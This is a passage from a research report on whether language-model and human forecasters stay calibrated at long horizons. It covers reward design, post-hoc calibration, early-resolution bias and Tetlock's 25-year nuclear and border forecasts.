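The reward adds one point to this score for a right answer, which makes the model less likely to answer "Unknown". Suppose the model's best guess has a chance $r$ of being right and it reports $q = r$ as its confidence. Its expected score is $r^2$, so a 10% guess scores only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this score alone gave that answer on about 40% of attempts. With the extra point, the same guess earns 0.11 on average, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of attempts. The extra point doesn't depend on $q$, so reporting $q = r$ still maximizes the expected reward. Training that rewarded only right answers produced worse scores than always reporting zero confidence.

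On one question, the model became less confident in its wrong answers as training progressed. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. After 400 steps, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, and after 800 steps, its answer was still wrong but its confidence had fallen to 30%.

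The final test used 302 questions from five news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. All of them resolved between May and August 2025, after the release of the underlying model. OpenForecaster-8B answered 33% correctly and had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. This shows transfer to later events and new news sources. But the questions were written from articles about things that had already happened, which can make them easier by revealing information that someone asking about 2031 wouldn't have. One question written this way was who would give Harvard a week to produce certain records, which reveals that somebody would.

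Scores fell gradually from May to August, though the trained models beat their untrained versions throughout. Chandak and colleagues expected the decline because later events are further in the future. But the models could read news published until a month before each question resolved, so the horizon from the latest news stayed about the same while the time since the models' training grew. The decline probably reflects ageing background knowledge more than a longer horizon. The later months also had fewer questions (47 in August, against 94 in May).

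Even a change of answer format can block transfer. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised the score on other open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086, but training on 20,000 yes/no questions raised it only to 0.004. Open-ended training alone did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus either. Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster recipe to a different model, GLM-4.5-Air, which had to search for information itself during the test. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. (These scores add up the errors over all possible outcomes, so they can be as high as 2.) The trained model searched and read less than the original, which probably hurt its performance.

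The improvement in calibration carried over to some tasks that don't involve forecasting. After training, OpenForecaster-8B's confidence matched its accuracy better on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (reasoning across many subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (reasoning in advanced science). This suggests that the model learned something general about when its answers are likely to be wrong. But these questions already have settled answers, while forecasting an event five years away also requires judging how much the world could change.

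Chandak and colleagues also tested the model on longer-range questions, about events up to 2028. They had no outcomes for these, so they checked whether the model's probabilities for related questions were consistent with each other. They report in the main text that training improved one measure of consistency by 44% and another by 19%, but the detailed results in the appendix show improvements of 15% and 4%. On one basic check, whether the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, training increased the errors by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second.

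Consistent forecasts can also be inaccurate. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening passes the consistency check even if the event's true chance is 20%. So the 2028 result shows that training made some answers about distant events more coherent, but it can't show whether training made them better calibrated or more skilful.

### Future-as-Label

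Turtel and colleagues generated the Future-as-Label questions from articles published before each forecast date, without using information about the outcome. A separate model with access to later news then looked up the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B and tested it on 500 questions generated the same way and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, all with forecast dates in February 2025 or later. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after sorting forecasts into ten bins.

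| Model | Brier, synthetic | Calibration error, synthetic | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

The untrained model did little better than answering 50% to every question. Training helped more on the Metaculus questions than on the synthetic ones, which is good evidence that the gains transfer to questions by new writers. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Metaculus questions concern better-known events with more news coverage. They mixed horizons within each training batch, but their published results pool all horizons.

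### Outcomes or market prices?

A model can be trained to match a market price instead of the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) argues that prices are better targets because they approximate an event's probability, while an outcome is only yes or no.

Levy first compared training on true probabilities with training on yes-or-no outcomes, using school mathematics problems whose answers, between 25 and 75, were treated as percentages. Models trained on the correct answers solved about 75% of the problems. Models trained only on a random yes or no, with the correct answer as the chance of a yes, averaged about 65%, slightly worse than models rewarded only for correct formatting. Levy then trained small models on the market prices of 512 Polymarket questions, and even the smallest model's forecasts ended up closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.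 In another attempt, models trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question.

Chandak and Turtel both trained successfully on outcomes, so that failure doesn't show that outcomes are unusable. Levy's method also divided the rewards for each question by their spread, which is common in other kinds of training but distorts forecasts. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's attempts cluster around 80%. Their Brier rewards are then four times as spread out when the event does not happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread therefore reduces how much the model learns from surprises, and a formula by Ye and colleagues implies that training would push the model toward 94%. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the spread made forecasts overconfident but left accuracy about the same. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using this step and says it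 weakens the outcome-based results.

Levy scored the price-trained models only against market prices, so the test shows that they learned to imitate the market but doesn't measure their calibration against outcomes.

A question that closes in 2030 has a market price today, so a model could learn from that price without waiting for the outcome. It would also learn the market's mistakes, including the discount on contracts that tie up money for years. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes another way to learn before a question resolves. An AI agent returns to an open question, compares its earlier forecasts with newer evidence, and revises the written guidance it uses for later forecasts on that question. Neither method provides the long-horizon outcomes needed to test calibration.

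### Which scoring rule?

All proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts, but they penalize errors differently. If an event happens, lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B with five different rules and tested them on 965 questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days.

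| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), stricter about low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), stricter near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

AUC measures discrimination as the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination. Since 28.5% of the events happened, forecasting 28.5% for every event would have given a Brier score of 0.204, so training with the Brier or logarithmic reward raised skill from about 9% to 19%.

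Most of this improvement came from better calibration. The logarithmic reward cut the calibration error by more than half but raised AUC by only 0.016. The differences between rewards are less certain, because the main comparison trained only one model per reward, on a single dataset. Three repeated runs with the Brier and logarithmic rewards showed that small differences in their overall scores depended on chance. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the study shows transfer only to new events of the same kind.

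### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If training mainly improves calibration, a simple formula might do much of the same work. The most common choice is Platt scaling, which changes a probability $p$ to $p'$ using two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The formula moves forecasts away from 50% if $a$ is above 1 and toward 50% if $a$ is between 0 and 1. Changing $b$ moves them all up or all down. When $a$ is positive, the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

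In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. Training had already removed nearly all the miscalibration that Platt scaling could fix. Training can improve more than calibration. When Ye and colleagues gave their trained model and the original model the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. The articles the trained model found also improved other models' scores, but only by 0.011 to 0.016.

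The right correction depends on the questions and the model. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) covers forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. By one definition, 94.1% of the trials were completed, and giving every trial the same probability scored 0.057. None of the four language models did better until Platt scaling lowered their scores to between 0.041 and 0.055. Like forecaster C in the earlier example, the models could tell which trials were more likely to be completed but gave the wrong probabilities.

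By contrast, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests a fixed correction with $a = \sqrt{3}$, which turns a forecast of 80% into 92%, on the theory that language models hedge. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.152 to 0.154.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. A small language model reads the question and another model's forecast, then produces a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 100% is. The curve's average is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. A yes or no outcome gives little information about the width, so the calibrator also learns from the spread of human forecasts or, on Polymarket, from how much the price moved.

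Dai and colleagues trained it on Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved before April 2025. They tested it on later questions from the same sites and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. They also tested isotonic regression, which replaces the Platt formula with a step function that never decreases. The table gives the calibration errors for Qwen3-32B.

| Method | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
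|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Future-as-Label training | 0.046 | 0.159 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |

On the familiar sites, isotonic regression calibrated the untrained model about as well as the Future-as-Label training did, and both had a Brier score of 0.137. On Kalshi, both left the model worse calibrated than no correction. So the transfer to new question writers that Turtel and colleagues found on Metaculus did not extend to Kalshi. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator did transfer, and OpenForecaster-8B was also better calibrated on Kalshi than its untrained version (0.093 against 0.116). Calibration can therefore fail to transfer between two prediction markets even without a longer horizon.

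### Does any correction use the horizon?

None of these corrections has a separate input for the horizon. Platt scaling and isotonic regression take only the probability as input, so they adjust a 70% forecast for next week and one for 2031 identically. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds an adjustment to Platt scaling for each source of ForecastBench questions, but none for the horizon, although the benchmark includes the same question at several horizons. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator's input may include a deadline in the question's text, but not the forecast date. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to older evidence unless it bears directly on the outcome, but it measures the evidence's age as of the forecast date, so the weighting doesn't depend on how far away the event is.

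Forecaster B from the earlier example keeps forecasting 60% and 10% as the horizon lengthens, while the true frequencies move toward 30%. The Platt formula can fully correct B's forecasts, but only with different parameters at each horizon.

| Horizon | True frequencies in B's two groups | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 60% and 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 45% and 20% | 0.46 | −0.39 |
| Far | 30% and 30% | 0 | −0.85 |

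A rule fitted at the near horizon would leave B's forecasts unchanged, but they need correcting at the other two horizons. Finding the correct $a$ and $b$ for the far horizon requires outcomes from that horizon, or a good reason to think that their trend continues.

Models that forecast numerical series have this problem in practice. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that miscalibration grows as forecasts extend further ahead. Isotonic regression cut the overall calibration error by 67% when fitted to randomly chosen periods, but by only 37% when fitted to past periods, the only ones a real forecaster could use.

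### Training on several horizons

Ye and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of horizon on training. They compared a model trained on several dates before each event with one trained on a single date per event. On 230 later events, training on several dates improved the Brier score more at longer horizons, by 0.017 in the last three days before resolution, 0.035 at three to seven days, 0.051 at seven to fourteen days, and 0.072 beyond that. But both models were trained on a mixture of early and late forecasts, so the comparison doesn't test whether training on short horizons transfers to longer ones absent from training.

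*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) covers longer horizons and makes the horizon part of each task. Its eight horizons run from 1 to 126 trading days, or about six months. The trained model beat every leading general-purpose model in the comparison. However, it predicts a stock's return instead of giving a probability, so the result doesn't measure the kind of calibration this report is about.

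None of these studies trains a model only on short-horizon questions and then tests it on long-horizon questions that have resolved. Researchers could now do this for a horizon of one year. They could take a model whose knowledge ends in early 2025, train it on questions that opened and closed within a month that spring, then give it news up to June 2025 and ask about events due in June 2026. Comparing it with the same model before this training, at both horizons, would show how much of the improvement in calibration carries over to the one-year horizon.

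## Why can a forecaster look calibrated over weeks and be wrong over years?

Until someone runs that experiment, the best approach is to work out what could break calibration at longer horizons and what should preserve it. Much of this is arithmetic. A mistaken belief that has almost no effect on a one-week forecast can make a five-year forecast badly wrong.

### Calibration belongs to a set of questions

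A forecaster is calibrated on some set of questions, and the same forecaster may be miscalibrated on another. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability $p$ to questions of several types. The share of them that happen is

$$f(p) = \sum_g w_g(p)\, f_g(p)$$

where $w_g$ is the share of those questions that are of type $g$, and $f_g$ is how often the events of that type happen. The forecaster is calibrated at $p$ if $f(p) = p$. This can be true because errors on different types cancel, in which case a new mix of questions breaks the calibration even though the forecaster hasn't changed.

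In a real example from the prediction market Kalshi, a price of 75 cents meant a probability of about 89% in politics and 69% in weather, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*. A pool with three political trades for every seven weather trades would look calibrated at that price. Without the weather trades, the price would be about 14 points too low. Long-horizon questions do have a different mix of topics, since hardly anyone bets on the weather years ahead.

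Within a subject, the needed correction also changes with the time left. For weather prices in the last hour, the Platt parameter $a$ is 0.69, so the prices are too extreme. More than a month ahead it is 1.37, so they are too close to 50%. A correction based on the last hour would move the early prices in the wrong direction. (About half of the variation in these estimates across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise, so the exact values are uncertain.)

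The evidence for language models is similar but weaker. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) reports a calibration error for GPT-5 of 0.09 on geopolitics and 0.26 on sport. Each category had only 25 questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have shown sizeable errors by chance.

One remedy is multicalibration, which requires a forecaster to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of questions. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) describes when this protects against a change in the mix of questions. The groups have to capture the density ratio, which is how much more common each kind of question is in the new set than in the old one. If politics goes from 30% of questions to 60%, its ratio is 2. If the old set has no five-year questions, their ratio is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply.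 The guarantee also requires the relationship between a question's features and its outcome to stay the same.

### An event with a constant yearly rate

Suppose an event has a constant rate $\lambda$ per year. The chance that it happens within $t$ years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

The true rate is 10% a year, but the forecaster believes it is 20%.

| | One week | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| True chance | 0.19% | 39% |
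| Forecast | 0.38% | 63% |
| Amount the error adds to the Brier score | 0.000004 | 0.057 |
| Skill relative to the true chance | −0.002 | −0.24 |
| Independent questions needed to expose the error | about 6,800 | about 32 |

The last row uses a standard test of whether the observed frequency differs from the forecast, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the error. If $p$ is the forecast and $q$ the true chance, the number of questions needed is

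$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)} + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{p-q}\right)^2$$

Across 6,800 one-week questions, the forecaster expects about 26 events, and about 13 happen. With a few hundred questions, she would expect one or two events and probably see one or none, so she would learn very little from the result.

The gap between the forecast and the true chance grows until about seven years, when the forecast is 75% and the true chance is 50%, and then shrinks. By thirty years the forecast is 99.8% and the true chance is 95%, because the event will almost certainly have happened by then at either rate.

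### Uncertainty about the rate

Now suppose the forecaster isn't sure of the rate and gives even odds to 2% and 38%. The average is still 20%, but the forecast becomes

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-e^{-0.02t}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-e^{-0.38t}\right)$$

Allowing for uncertainty about the rate barely changes the one-week forecast, from 0.384% to 0.383%. It lowers the five-year forecast from 63% to 47%, the average of 10% at the low rate and 85% at the high one. If the true rate is 10% a year, this reduces what the five-year forecast's error adds to the Brier score from 0.057 to 0.006.

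The same formula applies if half the events in a set have a rate of 2% a year and half have a rate of 38%. A forecaster who gives every event the average rate of 20% will be almost perfectly calibrated over one week, but their five-year forecasts will be 16 percentage points too high on average. Detecting this error would take about 73 independent five-year questions, or more than 800 million one-week questions.

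Engineers have known about this effect for decades. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes the statistician Frank Proschan's study of failures across a fleet of planes. The pooled failure rate seemed to fall over time, although each plane's record fitted a constant rate. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) warns of the same effect when different models of hard drive are pooled. The weaker drives fail first, so the remaining drives are increasingly the reliable ones.

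*A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) explains that the overall rate of such a mixture falls toward the lowest rate in it. In the example, the average rate among events that have not yet happened is 20% at the start, 17% after one year, 7% after five and 3% after ten. A forecaster who keeps using 20% fails to lower the estimate as years pass without the event.

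### A habit of expecting no change

Over short periods, most things stay as they are. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions that resolved within about three months, and only 29% resolved yes. Questions about whether a large institution's announced plan would happen within three months almost always resolved no.

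"Announced plans don't happen" is a good rule for questions that resolve within months, but it fails over years. If 5% of the remaining plans take effect each quarter, 95% of three-month questions about them resolve no. Over five years, or twenty quarters, 64% of the plans take effect ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

A forecaster can also look skilled just by giving low probabilities. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that prompts meant to improve a model's reasoning raised its probabilities, which hurt its score because most of the events didn't happen. Some developers now tell the model to expect this, as in one prompt in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which states that most questions of this kind resolve no. That may well help on the questions the prompt was written for, but a model that applied it to a five-year question would start with too low a probability.

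Training can reinforce habits that suit short horizons. Developers may sort training questions by date so that a model never learns about later events before forecasting earlier ones. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model then already knows what happened just before each question, so it only practises forecasting over short horizons.

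It isn't clear how strong this habit is in current models. The models Bosse and colleagues tested gave average probabilities of 37 to 42%, so they expected too much change, even over three months. Human forecasters also tend to overestimate the chance of a yes, and *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* suggests they do so more at longer horizons. But training on three-month questions would correct a model's forecasts downward, and the same correction could be too large for five-year questions.

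*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) shows a related error more directly, in an experiment that gave language models a chart of 40 past values and asked for later ones. Each value was a fraction $\rho$ of the previous value, plus random noise, so the best forecast $s$ steps ahead was $\rho^s$ times the latest value. With $\rho = 0.6$, the best forecast is 60% of the latest value one step ahead but only 8% five steps ahead.

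One step ahead, forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied close to the correct $\rho$, the share of each value that carries over to the next step. Five steps ahead, the implied $\rho$ was too high, meaning the models expected the latest value to persist for too long. This is consistent with a failure to transfer, although newer models have replaced all three and the forecasts were single numbers, not probabilities. The measure also exaggerates some errors. If $\rho$ is 0.2, a five-step forecast should ignore the latest value almost completely, but keeping just 3% of it implies a $\rho$ of 0.5.

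### Rates that change

The examples so far assume that each event's own rate stays constant, but many rates change. A hard drive can have one kind of fault that mostly appears early and another that comes with wear. The rates of independent faults add up, so the drive's total failure rate first falls and then rises. With a changing rate $\lambda(s)$, the formula becomes

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(s)\,ds\right)$$

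Suppose an event's rate is 10% a year now and doubles every two years, as it might if the event depends on a fast-improving technology. A forecaster who assumes the rate will stay at 10% gives the right probability for next week, but their five-year forecast is 35 percentage points too low.

| Forecaster's mistake | One week: forecast and truth | Five years: forecast and truth |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 20% when the rate is 10% | 0.38%, 0.19% | 63%, 39% |
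| Uses the average when rates are 2% and 38% | 0.384%, 0.383% | 63%, 47% |
| Assumes a constant 10% when the rate is growing | 0.192%, 0.193% | 39%, 74% |

This last mistake would produce yearly underestimates of AI progress like those Alexander describes. The mistakes push forecasts in different directions, so there is no general rule that long-range forecasts should be higher, lower or closer to 50%.

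### Questions that close early

A forecaster's record can also be misleading because a question such as "Will X happen by 2030?" usually closes early only if X happens. So the questions that have closed by 2027 but had later deadlines will mostly have resolved yes.

If 1,000 five-year questions cover events with a true rate of 10% a year, about 95 will have closed after one year, all with a yes. On those 95, a forecaster who correctly said 39% gets a Brier score of 0.37, while one who wrongly said 63% gets 0.14 (lower is better). Once all 1,000 have closed, their scores are 0.24 and 0.30. Training a model on the first 95 would teach it to forecast too high.

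Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low whenever he checked them before all the deadlines had passed. He then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of yes outcomes, given the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

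His example of a forecast that nobody can fairly judge yet is the US Geological Survey's 2008 estimate of the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. Counting only the earthquakes that have happened makes the forecasts look too low, but the areas that stay quiet can't count as misses for another decade.

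AI benchmarks have had the same problem. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could only have been included because they resolved early. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question can be graded before 2036 only if the answer is yes, so a model can infer the answer from the fact that the question is already being graded.

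Lehmann's solution is to score a question only after its deadline has passed, even if it closed early. Metaculus makes this adjustment in its public track record. ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid the problem because each forecast has a fixed date. Forecasters can also give a separate probability for each year, so that the early years can be scored without waiting for the last one.

### The case for transfer

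Calibration doesn't have to fail at long horizons. In the constant-rate formula, the horizon matters only through $\lambda t$, the rate multiplied by the time. Forecasting an event with a rate of 20% a week over five weeks is therefore the same problem as forecasting one with a rate of 20% a year over five years. A forecaster can learn to compound probabilities, and to allow for uncertain rates, from short questions about events with high rates. The earlier example required 800 million questions because its events had low rates.

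Good use of base rates should work at any horizon too. Someone who finds that an event happened 10 times in the past century can use that rate for next week or for the next five years. Prompting experiments offer only slight support. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a plain prompt on 100 questions. Asking models to start from the base rate improved the Brier score by 0.011, too little to distinguish from chance.

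A prompt about compounding probabilities over time had no clear effect either, but the questions resolved within weeks, so the test had little chance of detecting one. If an event occurs at a rate of 20% a year, adding up the weekly chances for four weeks gives a 1.54% chance that it happens at least once, while compounding them correctly gives 1.53%. Over five years, adding gives 99.8% and compounding gives 63%.

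Recognizing one's own ignorance should help even more at long horizons, as the example of the forecaster who allowed for both 2% and 38% showed. But a model that learns to do this on one kind of task may not apply it to another. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a model on trivia questions and tested it on school mathematics. When the training target came from the entropy, or spread, of the model's answers, the calibration error on mathematics fell from 32% to 3%. When the reward was a Brier score, the error after training was 33%, although the same reward had improved calibration on trivia.

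Calibration can therefore transfer between very different tasks, but this may depend on the training method. The Brier result is a concern because much forecasting training uses the Brier score as a reward. However, neither task involves predicting the future, and OpenForecaster-8B's calibration did carry over to other tasks after training with a Brier-based reward.

Logical consistency can also connect short-horizon forecasts to long-horizon ones. The chance that a treaty is signed by 2031 can't be lower than the chance that it is signed by 2027. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes a model that reads the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revises the forecasts together. These revisions cut such ordering violations by 83% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Averaging ten separate runs on the same question improved the score by 6.6%, so some of the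 gain may come from the extra forecasts. When the model read only the forecasts, without the reasoning, the gain was only 2.7%.

But coherence can't correct a wrong rate, such as the 20% in the first example.

The case for transfer is strongest for events with a long record and a stable rate. It is weaker for new technologies and changing institutions, because questions that resolve quickly give forecasters little practice in judging how a rate will change over several years.

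### Telling the two accounts apart

The useful comparison is between long questions about slow events and short questions about fast ones, matched by subject and with about the same $\lambda t$. Every deadline would need to have passed. If calibration depends on general skills such as compounding and allowing for ignorance, a forecaster should be about equally well calibrated on both sets. If it depends on habits that only suit short periods, or if rates change in ways the forecaster doesn't foresee, calibration should be worse on the long questions. Fitting the Platt parameters separately to each set would show any difference.

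The direction of the errors would help identify the cause. Forecasts that are about right over weeks but too high over years would suggest that the forecaster ignored differences between rates. Forecasts that are too low over years would suggest that the forecaster habitually expects no change or didn't notice that rates were growing.

ForecastBench could supply some of the long questions. Many of its dataset questions don't fit the formula, because values such as share prices can rise and then fall again. Questions such as whether a vaccine will have been developed for a particular infection fit much better. If these questions were independent, about 32 of them over five years would be enough to expose an error as large as the one in the first example. In practice it would take more, because one pandemic or one change in research funding could affect many vaccines at once.

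## How have human forecasters done on long-range questions?

People have long made forecasts decades ahead, and many of the deadlines have passed, but these old forecasts are hard to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for a track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little of use.

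Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 exercise predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at 232 million in 2000, but two later sources give different figures, and one of them counts only people aged 15 and over.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Measuring skill requires a baseline, such as a simple trend, and few studies included one. Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, because no one planned to check their forecasts. He commissioned a study of old long-range forecasts, and it had some of the same problems.

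The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies avoid most of these faults, but mostly at shorter horizons. His Good Judgment Project identified the first superforecasters from forecasts that mostly had horizons of one to six months, about as short as those of the questions used to train AI forecasters. Muehlhauser concludes that we can learn little from these forecasts about horizons of ten years.

Tetlock's earlier project, Expert Political Judgment, asked about events up to 25 years away, but few forecasts beyond five years had come due when he published the results in 2005. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Sempere quotes this line in a review of the long-term record in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. Muehlhauser went back to the 2005 figures and found a smaller decline than such claims had led him to expect.

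### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Some of the project's 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare nuclear weapons and test one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away. Each question's forecasts differ only in their horizon, as with ForecastBench's dataset questions.

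| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: base-rate forecast | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Borders: base-rate forecast | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The forecasters' scores get worse at longer horizons, but so does the base-rate forecast's. Only 2% of the nuclear questions had resolved yes after five years, against 12% after 25, so the outcomes were harder to predict at the longer horizon. Skill adjusts for this by measuring improvement over the base-rate forecast. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' skill fell from about 67% at ten years to 50% at 25, and the other forecasters' fell from about 33% to 20%. The five-year scores are too small and too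 heavily rounded to compare. On borders, both groups' skill was about a third at five and ten years and about an eighth at 25.

The forecasters therefore showed some skill at a 25-year horizon. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage because the base-rate forecast uses the frequencies that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

A follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, uses AUC (1 is perfect) to measure discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. On nuclear questions, as the forecast horizon grew from 5 to 25 years, the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while the other forecasters' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On border questions, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. On average, nuclear specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71 to 75% chance of declaring nuclear weapons within 25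 years, and the others gave them 51 to 54%. All three countries did so. The specialists' largest error was giving Iran a 52% chance, since it did not declare any.

The commentary takes up a suggestion by Treisman, one of the paper's reviewers in the same journal, about why the spread of nuclear weapons was easier to forecast than border changes. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for both. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, so expertise on one dispute helps little with the next.

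Calibration also held up fairly well. The table shows how far the average forecast was above or below the actual frequency, in percentage points.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | +2 | 0 | +6 |
| Borders | −3 | −1 | −3 |

However, easy cases make these averages look better. The scale ran in steps of ten points, and Tetlock and colleagues told forecasters to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to 0 than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the forecasts were zero. The bolder forecasts look worse. When non-specialists put the chance of a nuclear declaration above 50%, which on this scale means at least 60%, one happened 55% of the time, compared with 77% for specialists.

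Tetlock and colleagues also looked at how each person's forecasts grew with the horizon. At a constant rate, a 20% chance over the first five years compounds to 67% over 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or more ended up below the compounded figure, and the researchers suspect that they stayed too close to their first number. But some of them may have been right, because a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should end up below the compounded figure, as the earlier example with rates of 2% and 38% showed.

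The study is small. The nuclear results depend on three countries, and forecasters spent about a minute on each one. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, and they acknowledge that easy questions in a calm period may explain the success. So the study is good evidence that long-range skill is possible, but not of how common it is.

### PredictionBook and Metaculus

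Two websites for hobbyists, PredictionBook and Metaculus, hold far more forecasts, but at shorter horizons. PredictionBook users write their own questions and judge the outcomes themselves. Metaculus has stricter rules, and its public data include only a community forecast, a median weighted toward recent forecasts. Dillon's 2021 analysis for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, covers 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook.

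| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated | A 70% forecast after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 64% |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 53% |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 54% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 49% |

Surprisingly, forecasts made more than five years ahead scored better than those made less than a year ahead. The fourth column gives the score that the same probabilities would earn on average if they were perfectly calibrated, and it falls almost as much as the actual score. So nearly all of the improvement came from forecasters giving probabilities closer to 0 or 100%, which suggests that the long-horizon questions were easier.

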